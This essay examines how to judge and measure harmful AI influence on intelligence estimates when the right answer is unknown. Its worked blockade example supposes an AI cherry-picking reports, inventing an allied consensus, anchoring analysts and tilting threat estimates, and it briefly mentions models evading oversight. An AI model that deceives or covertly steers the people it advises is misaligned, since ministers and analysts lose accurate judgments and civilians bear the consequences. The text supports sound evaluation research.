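# Measuring Harmful AI Influence on Strategic Judgments When the Right Answer Is Unknown

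## Why strategic judgments are hard to mark right or wrong

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment about something a government wants to know and cannot simply look up, such as whether a rival's leaders mean to attack or how a neighbour would react to a new military base. A policy assessment goes further and compares courses of action, for instance by judging whether sanctions would change the rival's mind. Both consist largely of strategic judgments, which are assessments or recommendations about what other states or organisations will do and how to respond. Their readers are ministers, generals and senior officials, who have neither the time nor the access to study the material themselves. In *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, Martin describes these decision-makers as delegating both the collection and the interpretation of information to an intelligence service.

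*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) divides this work in Britain into four stages. Officials set the questions, agencies collect material, all-source analysts weigh it with everything else known on the subject, and decision-makers receive the finished papers. They use these papers to make decisions such as whether to authorise military action.

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, imagines a briefing officer who points to a map and makes three statements. The first is that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which photographs have confirmed. The second is that it is almost certainly a military airfield. This is an inference, which Kent considers about 90 per cent likely to be right, but somebody knows the answer. The third is that the country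 that built the airfield will probably, sooner or later, lengthen the runways and use it as a strategic staging base. Possibly no living person knows whether this will happen, since the country's own leaders may not have decided. Kent thought that the most important passages of intelligence writing contain far more inference and forecast than fact, because rivals guard most closely the things one most wants to know about them.

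Kent also believed that analysts would soon forecast world events with scientific accuracy. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), an essay on Kent's office, judges that belief to have been hubris. Better methods can reduce doubt about what an airfield is for, but they help much less with predicting a decision that nobody has made yet.

### Where AI enters the work

For some years, intelligence agencies have used AI mostly to collect and sort information. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes a US National Security Agency programme that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can find the relevant messages among millions of intercepts. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise public sources.

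In a speech on 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced plans that would bring AI closer to the judgment itself. He said the agency would add AI "coworkers" to its analytic platforms. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports his promise that these tools would not do the analysts' thinking but would "help draft key judgments", edit for clarity and compare drafts against the agency's standards. Key judgments are the main conclusions at the front of an estimate, and a busy reader may read only those. Ellis also said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes that report as having no human involvement, which goes further than the quoted parts of the speech.

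In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, Graves (2026) takes Ellis's remarks to mean that AI is now part of the process that turns raw reporting into the judgments that reach the president. Before an analyst begins to reason, an AI system may have selected which reports to include, ranked some connections as important, and framed the uncertainty in one direction. It is harder for the analyst to dispute the omission of a report they have never seen than a claim on the page. Graves distinguishes this from the familiar accuracy problem of a model making up a bad answer.

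Suppose an analyst has to estimate the chance that state A will blockade state B within 18 months, and to say whether sanctions would prevent it. The analyst first estimates 30 per cent. After working for a day with an AI that searches and summarises the files and comments on drafts, the analyst raises the estimate to 60 per cent and adds that sanctions would reduce the risk to 10 per cent.

The AI may have found something the analyst missed. It may also have steered the analyst, meaning it moved the judgment in a particular direction, whether by design or as a side effect of training. The worst case is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Safety tests of an AI that might work against its users need an agreed sign that it succeeded. In a test on arithmetic or computer code, the sign can be a wrong answer that the user accepted. This requires ground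 truth, an agreed correct answer to mark the judgment against, and there is none for the blockade on the day the analyst submits the draft.

### Contested, delayed and counterfactual answers

Strategic judgments can lack ground truth for several reasons, which affect a test in different ways. One is that the answer is contested, meaning that competent people disagree about it and no procedure they all accept would settle the matter. In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate on whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year, concluding that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent, a member of the board that had approved the text, recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the questioner,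 whose staff had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell somewhere in between.

Part of this was confusion over words, and Kent's remedy was a table in which "probable" meant about 75 per cent and "almost certain" about 93. But the table would only have exposed the disagreement, without showing which member was right, and the events of 1951 did not fully settle that either. No invasion came. The lowest member's estimate implied an 80 per cent chance of that outcome and the highest member's implied 20 per cent, so the outcome favours the low estimate by four to one. Someone who began evenly divided between the two should have ended up 80 per cent confident in the lower. This is real evidence but far from conclusive, and it favours the low estimate over Kent's own estimate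 of a 65 per cent chance of invasion by only a little over two to one.

The blockade question has the same problem even before anyone estimates the odds. If state A's coastguard starts to inspect every second ship bound for B, some experts will call it a blockade and others a customs dispute. Whether sanctions are a good idea also depends on how much hardship, at home or among A's civilians, is acceptable in exchange for a lower risk of war, so two advisers could agree on every probability and still recommend opposite policies.

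A delayed answer comes only after the decision has been made. On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and caught it largely unprepared. Israel had received plenty of reports of their preparations. But as Graves recounts, it also trusted an assumption, known as the "conceptzia", that Egypt would hold off until it had command of the air and that Syria would never fight on its own. This assumption had led analysts to discount the evidence against it, and the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, later put it at the centre of the failure.

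A simple count of wrong answers would have made the assumption look reliable. Someone who forecast "no war this week" every week from the start of 1973 would have been right about 39 times before being wrong once. The warning signs were also hard to interpret. INSS (2024), a publication of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, cites the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's point that intelligence services receive thousands of signals before an attack, some indicative and some misleading, and can tell them apart only in hindsight. On 5 October Israeli military intelligence circulated a review with a long list of warning signs. By then, five of its six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but none of the review's political and military readers knew this. An evaluator who marked the review would not have been marking what most of those analysts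 believed.

Some of the evidence came out long after the war. King Hussein of Jordan brought Israel's prime minister a warning before the attack, but according to Brookings' *Enigma*, no public account of it emerged until 1993, and the king spread a story that would have made such a warning impossible. For the blockade, the outcome won't be known for at least 18 months. By then the AI's developer will probably have replaced the model, and ministers will long since have acted on the estimate or ignored it.

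A counterfactual answer depends on events that never happened. Warnings are the hardest case, because they are meant to get someone to prevent what they warn of, and a warning that succeeds looks false. In the spring of 1973, five months before the real attack, reports reached Israel that Egypt planned to strike in mid-May. On the usual account, the defence minister and the chief of staff moved to prepare the army for war, while Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, said that no war would come. The Egyptian army stood down, and insiders praised Zeira for keeping his nerve.

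Zeira may have been right that Egypt did not intend to attack that month. Or Egypt may have intended to attack but postponed after seeing the preparations, in which case the alarm was justified and looked wrong only because the preparations worked. Historians also disagree about the preparations themselves. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* argues that the steps Israel took in those weeks concerned the medium and long run, and that reserves were called up for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If so, Egypt had much less to be deterred by, unless it misread the call-up as a mobilisation for war. The same article contends that the arrival of Libyan and Iraqi warplanes in Egypt that April had already met the condition under which Israeli intelligence expected war to become possible. If that is right, people had even less reason to be reassured by the quiet May. Repeated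 alarms that are not followed by war also change how people interpret the next one, a "cry wolf" effect that INSS describes in countries that live with constant tension.

In the blockade example, a self-defeating warning can make the outcome useless for evaluating the AI's advice. Suppose ministers read the analyst's draft and impose sanctions. In one version, the AI was right that the risk was 60 per cent, and the sanctions cut it to 10. In another, the AI had exaggerated sixfold, so the risk was 10 per cent from the start, and the sanctions impoverished people without reducing it. The chance of no blockade is 90 per cent in both versions, so the quiet 18 months are no evidence of whether the advice was good or bad. In the Yugoslav case, the outcome was four times as likely under one board member's estimate as under another's. Here the ratio is one to one, and a thousand similar cases would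 not change it.

If ministers ignore the draft, they will learn something about the 60 per cent figure but nothing about whether sanctions would have worked, because they will see only what happens without them. An archive or a defector may one day reveal what A's leaders had planned, which would make part of the counterfactual question a delayed one that can be answered later. The rest would remain unanswered, because leaders who never faced the choice may not have known themselves what they would have done.

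### An error of fact

Some of what an AI contributes to an intelligence report can be checked. In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story for CNN that September. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached a conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a report in the standard format. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air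 when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

The format seems to have mattered, because the familiar layout made the claim look like ordinary intelligence work. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the same CIA journal as Martin's article, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. CNN also found that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

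Yet this mistake was relatively easy to check, because the ship's cargo was already a fact before anybody asked the chatbot, just as Kent's airfield either was or was not military. Officials with access to the intelligence could go back to it, and did so in time. Outsiders have less to check, since the story rests on four anonymous sources and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which carries a news agency's version, adds that CNN did not say where the ship was bound. Even so, somebody can find out what the cargo was.

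One of the sources said that the episode "almost started a war". Unlike a claim about the cargo, this can't be checked against manifests, because it concerns how China would have responded to a boarding that never took place. If the chatbot had instead suggested that China would supply Iran's weapons programme within the year, officials could have weighed its reasoning and sources, but they would have had no cargo to inspect. The chatbot got a fact wrong, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was pushing anyone towards a confrontation. A test that counts factual errors would detect a system prone to such mistakes, but it could still pass one that gets every fact right and shifts the estimate of A's intentions by 30 points.

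### How little public testing there is

In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), Pozniak and Sania of Harvard's Belfer Center try to explain in general terms why the usual methods of testing AI are hard to apply to foreign policy. They group the problems under representation, inference and specification.

Representation is the difficulty of writing the situation down as a test. In the board game *Diplomacy*, which is popular with AI researchers, the map and the legal moves are fixed. Real governments can choose from an enormous range of proposals, legal instruments and tactics, and even negotiate away the institutions that enforce the rules. A multiple-choice question about the blockade would have to list A's options in advance, but A might do something not on the list.

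Inference here means working out the true state of affairs from noisy information. Preferences are partly private, and nobody observes the counterfactuals. In strategic judgment, unlike weather forecasting, the other side is also trying to mislead. State A has good reason to look readier for a blockade than it is if it wants concessions, or less ready if it wants surprise. Delayed and counterfactual answers are mostly problems of inference, as are contested answers where experts read the same evidence differently.

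Specification is the problem of defining success. A government may want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own political survival at the same time, and there is no agreed formula for trading these off against each other. Pozniak and Sania conclude that defining success is partly a political act. For example, an evaluator who grades advice on sanctions by whether it lowered the risk of a blockade has already decided that the cost of the sanctions matters less than that risk.

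They also measured how much public research deals with this. From a merged collection of papers on AI, AI governance and related subjects, dated from 2018 to 22 April 2026, they screened 79,954 records by matching words in titles and abstracts. They then examined the 1,370 most likely candidates more closely, using language models and some labelling by hand. Twelve papers remained, about 0.015 per cent of the records screened. Seven use stand-ins for statecraft, mainly *Diplomacy* and games like *Civilization*. The other five deal with real-world matters, including the risk that language models escalate a crisis, the differences between models and human experts in wargames, and the leanings of models on territorial disputes. Their titles suggest that most of these five study what a model itself chooses or favours. None of the titles mentions how far a model shifts its user's judgment.

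The percentage means little, since most papers on AI have no reason to discuss foreign policy. The absolute number is more informative, but it is probably an undercount, because the search could have missed papers whose abstracts never mention diplomacy or war. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 of the records that their screen would have discarded and found no relevant papers. If they drew the 500 at random, that result is still compatible with about 0.6 per cent of the more than 78,000 discarded records being relevant, or over 400 papers. That many seems unlikely, but a few dozen would not be surprising. Governments and their suppliers may also run classified tests that no search of public work can find, as Pozniak and Sania acknowledge.

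They propose breaking foreign-policy work into bounded tasks and stating for each one what an evaluator can check directly, what experts must judge, and what the test should treat as unresolvable. For the invented blockade, an evaluator could check directly whether the draft cites its sources faithfully, and experts could judge whether it overlooks an option open to state A. The test would treat as unresolvable the question of whether sanctions would have prevented a blockade that never came.

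## What makes influence harmful

Useful advice sometimes changes people's minds, so the analyst's move from 30 to 60 per cent in the blockade example is not harmful in itself. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss proposals to class all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it hurts anyone. They object that this would make a tutoring program manipulative for choosing the order of maths exercises, because it is meant to change what students believe.

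An AI can also do harm by keeping an estimate from changing when it should. Suppose new satellite pictures should have raised the analyst's estimate from 30 to 60 per cent, but the AI buried them in an appendix and the estimate stayed at 30. An evaluator who looks only for changes in the estimate would miss this harm.

An evaluator therefore needs some reason to call a particular influence harmful. The influence may have left the person worse off or further from the truth (the outcome definition), or it may have bypassed or weakened their reasoning (the process definition). The AI's preference may have replaced that of its principal, the person or institution it is supposed to serve (the authority definition). Or perhaps the person would reject the influence if they understood it (the endorsement definition).

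### Ending up worse off

The truth here means the best estimate anyone could have made from all the evidence that existed that day. By moving the analyst from 30 to 60 per cent, the AI brought the analyst closer to the truth if it was above 45 per cent and further away if it was below. Under the outcome definition, which is based on accuracy, the influence was harmful only in the second case, and nobody knows which case applies.

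"Worse off" also needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues cite a formal definition by Richens and others, on which an action harms a person if they would have been better off on balance without it. The simplest comparison is with the person's state beforehand, but people also change their minds without an AI, often for good reasons. After a day alone with the files, the analyst might have reached 40 per cent, and the AI would then account for only 20 of the 30 points. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate the "natural shifts" people would have gone through without the system, but warn that the choice of baseline involves hidden value judgments. An analyst without the AI might have used a search engine, a rival company's AI, or a colleague with strong opinions about state A. No baseline is neutral, and the natural shift may itself be towards error.

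Civilians would also suffer more from a bad estimate than the analyst would, since sanctions would hurt A's civilians and a blockade the analyst failed to anticipate would hurt B's.

### Bypassed reasoning

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the process definition in a form evaluators can use. An AI's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to convince them by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Both definitions cover output that reinforces or changes a belief.

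This leads to a distinction between two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to a person's autonomy or reasoning, whatever they end up believing. Outcome harm is any bad result of the new belief or action. On this view, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either can lead to outcome harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) adds that manipulation causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting change is against the person's interests.

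In the blockade example, the AI might falsely tell the analyst that most allied agencies already put the risk above 50 per cent. It might mention a figure of 80 per cent before showing any evidence, so that the analyst adjusts downwards from that figure, a bias known as anchoring. Or it might keep bringing up the analyst's past mistakes until they trust the AI more than themselves. An evaluator could find each of these tactics in the session log without knowing anything about A's plans.

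Influence can also cause process harm while appearing rigorous. El-Sayed and colleagues say that an argument is not rational persuasion if it uses technical terms its audience cannot follow, even if the argument is correct. An AI that gets a minister to accept the 60 per cent by presenting a statistical annex the minister cannot understand has not given the minister a reason to accept it.

It is difficult to define which kinds of influence count as manipulation. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), tests the main theories against ten everyday tactics, from charm to nagging. If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, none of the ten qualifies. If it has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips don't count, because their targets usually notice them. If it includes every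 non-rational influence, graphic warnings about smoking count too. Theories that treat manipulation as trickery cover the false claim about allied agencies, but not an AI that adds the same warning to every draft until the analyst gives in. That case requires a theory that treats manipulation as pressure.

Some philosophers conclude that no definition of manipulation will cover every case. Noggle cites Anne Barnhill's suggestion that, in applied work, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. This approach suits evaluators because two graders who disagree about the word "manipulation" can still agree that the AI claimed a consensus that doesn't exist.

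### Whose preference decides

Intelligence services had a version of the authority definition long before AI. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026), written by a former CIA analyst who also served in the White House, uses Mark Lowenthal's image of a semipermeable membrane between analysis and policy. Questions and information pass through freely, but the separation is broken when analysts advocate a policy or policymakers try to skew a conclusion.

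An AI could influence a decision harmfully without advocating anything. Suppose it treats a missed blockade as far worse than a false alarm, and so raises its estimates of every threat. Ministers asked for a probability, but they receive one mixed with the AI's view of acceptable risk. They will probably add their own caution on top. If they would impose sanctions at any probability over 50 per cent, the raised estimate may lead them to impose sanctions they would otherwise have rejected.

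The weak point is the word "principal", which could refer to several people with conflicting interests. Curlee recalls that in Baghdad in March 2005, an hour before a call with the president, a general sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. She printed the result. If an AI had made that edit at the general's request, it would have done what the general wanted and misled the president. The same conflict could arise between the analyst who uses the AI, the agency that bought it and the ministers who read the draft. An evaluator has to decide whose preferences count before measuring anything, because that decision alone determines whether an AI that flatters its immediate user passes.

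### What the person would accept

Carroll and colleagues consider someone persuaded, not manipulated, if they are aware of an influence and meaningfully assent to it. Alan Strudler's account, one of those collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, can almost be used as a test. He describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. An evaluator can break the chain by revealing it. Suppose the evaluator tells the analyst that the AI left out three reports of A's ships returning to port, and the analyst's estimate falls from 60 to 40. Then 20 points of the shift caused by the AI depended on the analyst not knowing about the omission.

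*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. It tests whether an interface that discloses manipulation during a conversation can counter the manipulation's effect on beliefs.

The endorsement definition also permits one-sided argument that the analyst has agreed to. For example, an agency may want an AI to play devil's advocate and argue the strongest case for an imminent blockade. The analyst knows what the AI is doing and has asked for it.

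But people can approve or disapprove for bad reasons. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how they would like to be influenced, and asking again afterwards whether they approve of the change. Users may approve afterwards because of the influence itself, and their earlier preferences may protect a dogma. For example, an Israeli analyst attached to the "conceptzia" in 1973 might have refused any tool designed to undermine it. Sarah Buss, whose argument Noggle also discusses, denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, since people welcome much of it in courtship. Her objection matters less for intelligence work, where analysts have little reason to want to be manipulated into changing their estimates.

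### The law, the code and Google's framework

*Article 5* of the EU's AI Act considers both process and outcome. It bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, requires all of these conditions to be met, so the ban doesn't cover an AI that manipulates the analyst without a likelihood of significant harm. The harm may be to other people, which would include A's civilians. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its wording is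 more useful here as a definition than as a rule for spy agencies.

The EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models is broader. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and names both large populations and high-stakes decision-makers as possible targets. It includes persuasion among the means of distorting beliefs or behaviour, so a developer cannot dismiss the risk just because its model persuades without lying. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must develop scenarios for each risk they identify, analyse the risk, and decide whether it is acceptable before going ahead. A reasonable scenario would be a model misleading a minister about a blockade.

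Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in the version of 17 April, sets a capability threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it could use manipulation to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so the threshold defines harm by outcome, against a fixed baseline. Google calls the threshold exploratory.

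Google's framework classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, meaning that somebody uses the model to cause harm. This fits the blockade example poorly, because nobody is using the model to cause harm if a quirk of its training skews the analyst's estimate. The framework covers misaligned models separately, but its threshold there concerns models that could evade oversight and undermine human control. Google also argues for moderate security measures partly because manipulation does its damage slowly and society can defend itself against misuse on a large scale. Neither reason applies to a classified draft that a handful of ministers read before a vote on sanctions.

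Akbulut and colleagues read both the Act and the code as defining manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Outcomes do seem to decide cases under the Act, although the Act also requires impaired decision-making as a separate condition.

### Four hard cases

**True but selective evidence.** The AI has 20 genuine reports on A's navy. Twelve suggest preparations for a blockade and eight suggest routine exercises. In its draft, the AI cites the 12 and leaves out the eight because they weaken the case. Every sentence in the draft is true. Carroll and colleagues give a smaller example, in which someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes.

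El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways a model can manipulate, so this is process harm. Every summary omits something, but that does not excuse choosing reports for the conclusion they support rather than for their relevance. Noggle's article rejects the same excuse for "nudges" with the example of a crowded subway carriage, where passengers will inevitably bump into each other but a man is still not entitled to bump his rival for a job out of the door. If the AI chose the reports for their conclusion, it also put its own preference in place of the ministers' wish to be informed, and the analyst would object on finding out. The omission may not have moved the estimate away from the truth, because the eight missing reports might have been A's disinformation.

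**Honest persuasion towards a mistaken view.** The AI presents all 20 reports, explains its reasoning and states its doubts, and the analyst's estimate moves to 60 per cent. But A planted several of the reports to look more dangerous than it is, and the best estimate would have been 10 per cent. El-Sayed and colleagues give a similar everyday example, in which someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

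This is harmful only under the outcome definition. If the analyst learned that the reports were false, they would have discovered something about A. They would reject the reports but could still endorse everything the AI did with them.

An AI can manipulate someone towards a correct view. Suppose an analyst keeps an estimate of 30 per cent out of habit. The AI invents a consensus among allied agencies and frightens the analyst into raising the estimate to 60 per cent, which happens to be the best estimate. The analyst is now more accurate, so there is no outcome harm by that measure, but there is clearly process harm. Many philosophers would call such manipulation wrong *pro tanto*, which means that the manipulation always counts against the act, even when a good result outweighs it. According to Noggle, Massimo Renzo argues that manipulating people for their own good still imposes the manipulator's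 end on them.

Such influence also causes practical problems. If a minister asks why the estimate doubled, the analyst can only cite a consensus that does not exist. An AI that can frighten people into accepting a correct estimate can also frighten them into accepting a wrong one.

**Unintended bias.** During training, human raters penalized the model heavily for missing threats and only lightly for exaggerating them, so it now adds about ten points to its estimate of every threat. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) note in *Unknown Unknowns* that training on human ratings can produce such side effects, including models that mirror their users' beliefs or defend wrong claims too persuasively.

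Whether the process of influence is judged harmful depends on whether manipulation requires intent. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulative output does not mention intent, whereas Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" circumventing a person's reason. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* holds that the ban in Article 5 applies even without an intention to manipulate. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the draft law, uses the word "purposefully" to distinguish a systematic pattern that serves to bring about an outcome from chance behaviour.

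Carroll and colleagues report a definition that could help to tell a habit from an aim. Kenton and others define an agent roughly as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If a model has been adding ten points to its figures, an evaluator could tell it that analysts now subtract ten from all of them. A model that was trying to lead analysts to a particular conclusion would start adding 20, while one with only a habit would go on adding ten.

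In both cases, the raters' attitude to false alarms has replaced the ministers' own. The ministers would want to know this, though they might not care which case it was.

| Case | Outcome (accuracy) | Process | Authority | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but selective evidence | Only if the estimate ends further from the truth | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Honest persuasion towards a mistaken view | Harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful |
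| Manipulation towards a correct view | Not harmful | Harmful | Harmful, unless the principal allows such methods | Probably harmful, though the analyst may forgive it later |
| A tilt nobody intended | Only if the estimate ends further from the truth | Depends on whether intent is required | Harmful | Harmful if the analyst would object on learning of it |

### What an evaluator has to observe

The accuracy version of the outcome definition requires ground truth. Without it, an evaluator can measure a proxy. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, used changes in beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm in an experiment with 10,101 people. But measuring the size of a shift doesn't show whether it was for the better, so the analyst's 30-point shift would look the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

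To apply the process definition, an evaluator needs the session log and the material available to the AI. The evaluator still needs some ground truth, but only about settled facts, such as whether allied agencies had put the risk above 50 per cent. Experts must judge whether an omitted report was relevant or an argument was sound, and they may disagree for the same reasons that they disagree about the blockade.

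Carroll and colleagues find broad agreement that a deceiver intends to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. To identify deception by this definition, an evaluator does not need to know A's plans but does need to know what the AI believes. According to Noggle, philosophers who treat manipulation as trickery disagree about whether a belief counts as faulty when the manipulator regards it as faulty or only when it really is. For the blockade, an evaluator can use only the manipulator's view, and would have to infer it, for instance from what the model answers when it has nobody to persuade.

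To apply the authority definition, an evaluator needs a statement of what the principal asked for, including how the principal weighs false alarms against missed threats. Governments rarely write this down. The evaluator also needs many of the AI's answers, because the evidence might explain a single high estimate but is less likely to explain a lean in the same direction across dozens of unrelated crises.

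To test endorsement, the evaluator has to tell people about the influence and record how they respond. Carroll and colleagues warn that merely asking people whether an AI changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes. An analyst who hears the word "manipulation" may also retreat from a good estimate. A fair test would therefore give the same kind of warning to analysts whose AI had behaved well, and count only the difference between the two groups' responses.

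### Harm done by fair argument

Process definitions exclude the disastrous harm that honest arguments can cause. If the analyst's 60 per cent rests on planted reports and ministers impoverish A's civilians because of it, those civilians are harmed even if the AI argued honestly. A sufficiently capable AI might also build a fair case for almost any conclusion on a disputed question. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that rational persuasion can cause outcome harm, and Akbulut and colleagues treat the question as out of scope.

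El-Sayed and colleagues defend their focus on process partly on practical grounds. People agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than that a given outcome is bad, and outcomes have so many causes that it is hard to trace them to a conversation. Both points are especially strong for strategic judgments. El-Sayed and colleagues also argue that manipulation tends to produce bad outcomes because it prevents people from making a well-informed choice. This empirical claim is so far shaky, since Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds.

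An evaluator can close part of the gap by examining many conversations together. An AI that argues fairly every time, but only ever for the higher threat estimate, is selecting its cases much as another AI might select its reports. The rest of the gap is honest reasoning from bad evidence, such as planted files. A careful human given the same files would probably have made the same mistake, so the remedy is to check the files.

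That reply is weakest when many people rely on the same model. Human analysts in five allied agencies might read the planted reports differently, and their disagreement would give ministers a reason to look again. If all five agencies consult one AI, the same honest mistake can reach them all. Each log would contain a fair argument, and ministers would see the agencies agree.

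## Measuring how far an AI moves a judgment

Displacement is the difference between the judgment a person reaches with an AI and the one reached in a comparison condition. If the blockade analyst, who reached 60 per cent with the AI, would have reached 40 per cent after a day alone with the files, the displacement is 20 points. Evaluators cannot observe the same analyst spending the same day both with and without the AI, so they compare groups.

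### How the experiment works

Suppose an agency gives 64 analysts the same file on state A. It uses an invented case, because on a live one a deliberately slanted AI could end up shaping what ministers read. The experiment has five steps:

1. Each analyst reads the file and writes down the probability of a blockade within 18 months. This is the initial judgment.
2. A computer assigns each analyst at random to one of two AIs. Both run on the same model, but hidden instructions tell one to argue that the risk is high and the other that it is low.
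3. The analyst discusses the file with the AI for an hour.
4. The analyst writes down a final probability.
5. The analyst takes a decision that has a cost, such as how to divide ten surveillance flights between A's ports and another region that needs them. This is the behavioural test.

The evaluator gives an AI a conclusion to promote, called its assigned target, and the AI succeeds to the extent that analysts move towards it. Suppose analysts whose AI argued for a high risk finish with an average estimate of 62 per cent, and those whose AI argued for a low risk finish with 48 per cent. Analysts were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups differed only by chance at the start, and the best estimate of how far apart the AIs moved their judgments is 14 points. This calculation doesn't use the true risk, so the evaluator doesn't need to decide which conclusion is correct.

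*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an election study in *Nature* that used the same design. More than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The researchers could measure this shift without deciding who deserved to win.

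A person's initial judgment helps show how strongly they resisted an AI's advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports a small game in which 69 people made a forecast, received advice and then made a final forecast. When players saw recommendations from two AIs, they gave their own first forecast roughly a third of the weight in their final one. An analyst who did the same would move from 30 per cent to 60 if both AIs recommended 75. If both AIs had recommended 60, the same move would mean that the analyst had abandoned the first judgment entirely.

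Evaluators can also track how a person's judgment moves during the conversation. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used a language model to rate how much each message from 403 participants agreed with the position the AI was advocating. Participants moved towards that position round by round, though more slowly on political topics. In the blockade experiment, evaluators could use similar ratings to see whether the analyst's estimate jumped after the AI pointed out an overlooked report or after it invented a consensus among allied agencies.

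### How many analysts it takes

Two groups of analysts will rarely have exactly the same average, even if the AIs have no effect. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ d²

Here d is the displacement the evaluator wants to detect. SD, the standard deviation, measures how widely the final estimates spread around their group's average. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent if the AIs have no effect. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80 per cent power, which is its chance of detecting a real displacement of size d.

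With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 14-point displacement takes 2 × 7.85 × 400 ÷ 196, or about 32 analysts per group. Detecting a 5-point displacement takes 2 × 7.85 × 400 ÷ 25, or about 251 per group. Five points can matter a great deal if ministers would impose sanctions at 50 per cent and the estimate would otherwise have been 48.

With 32 analysts per group, the 14-point result would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about ten points either way, so the true displacement could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 24 points.

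Measuring the smaller displacement requires 502 analysts in total. Few governments employ that many specialists on one rival's navy, and not all of them would take part. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and offered them a small bonus on their course grade, but only 236 completed the survey. At that rate, an agency would have to invite about 1,125 specialists to get 502.

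An agency with 40 specialists could reliably detect only a displacement of about 18 points or more. If it found no significant difference, the AI might still be moving estimates by ten points.

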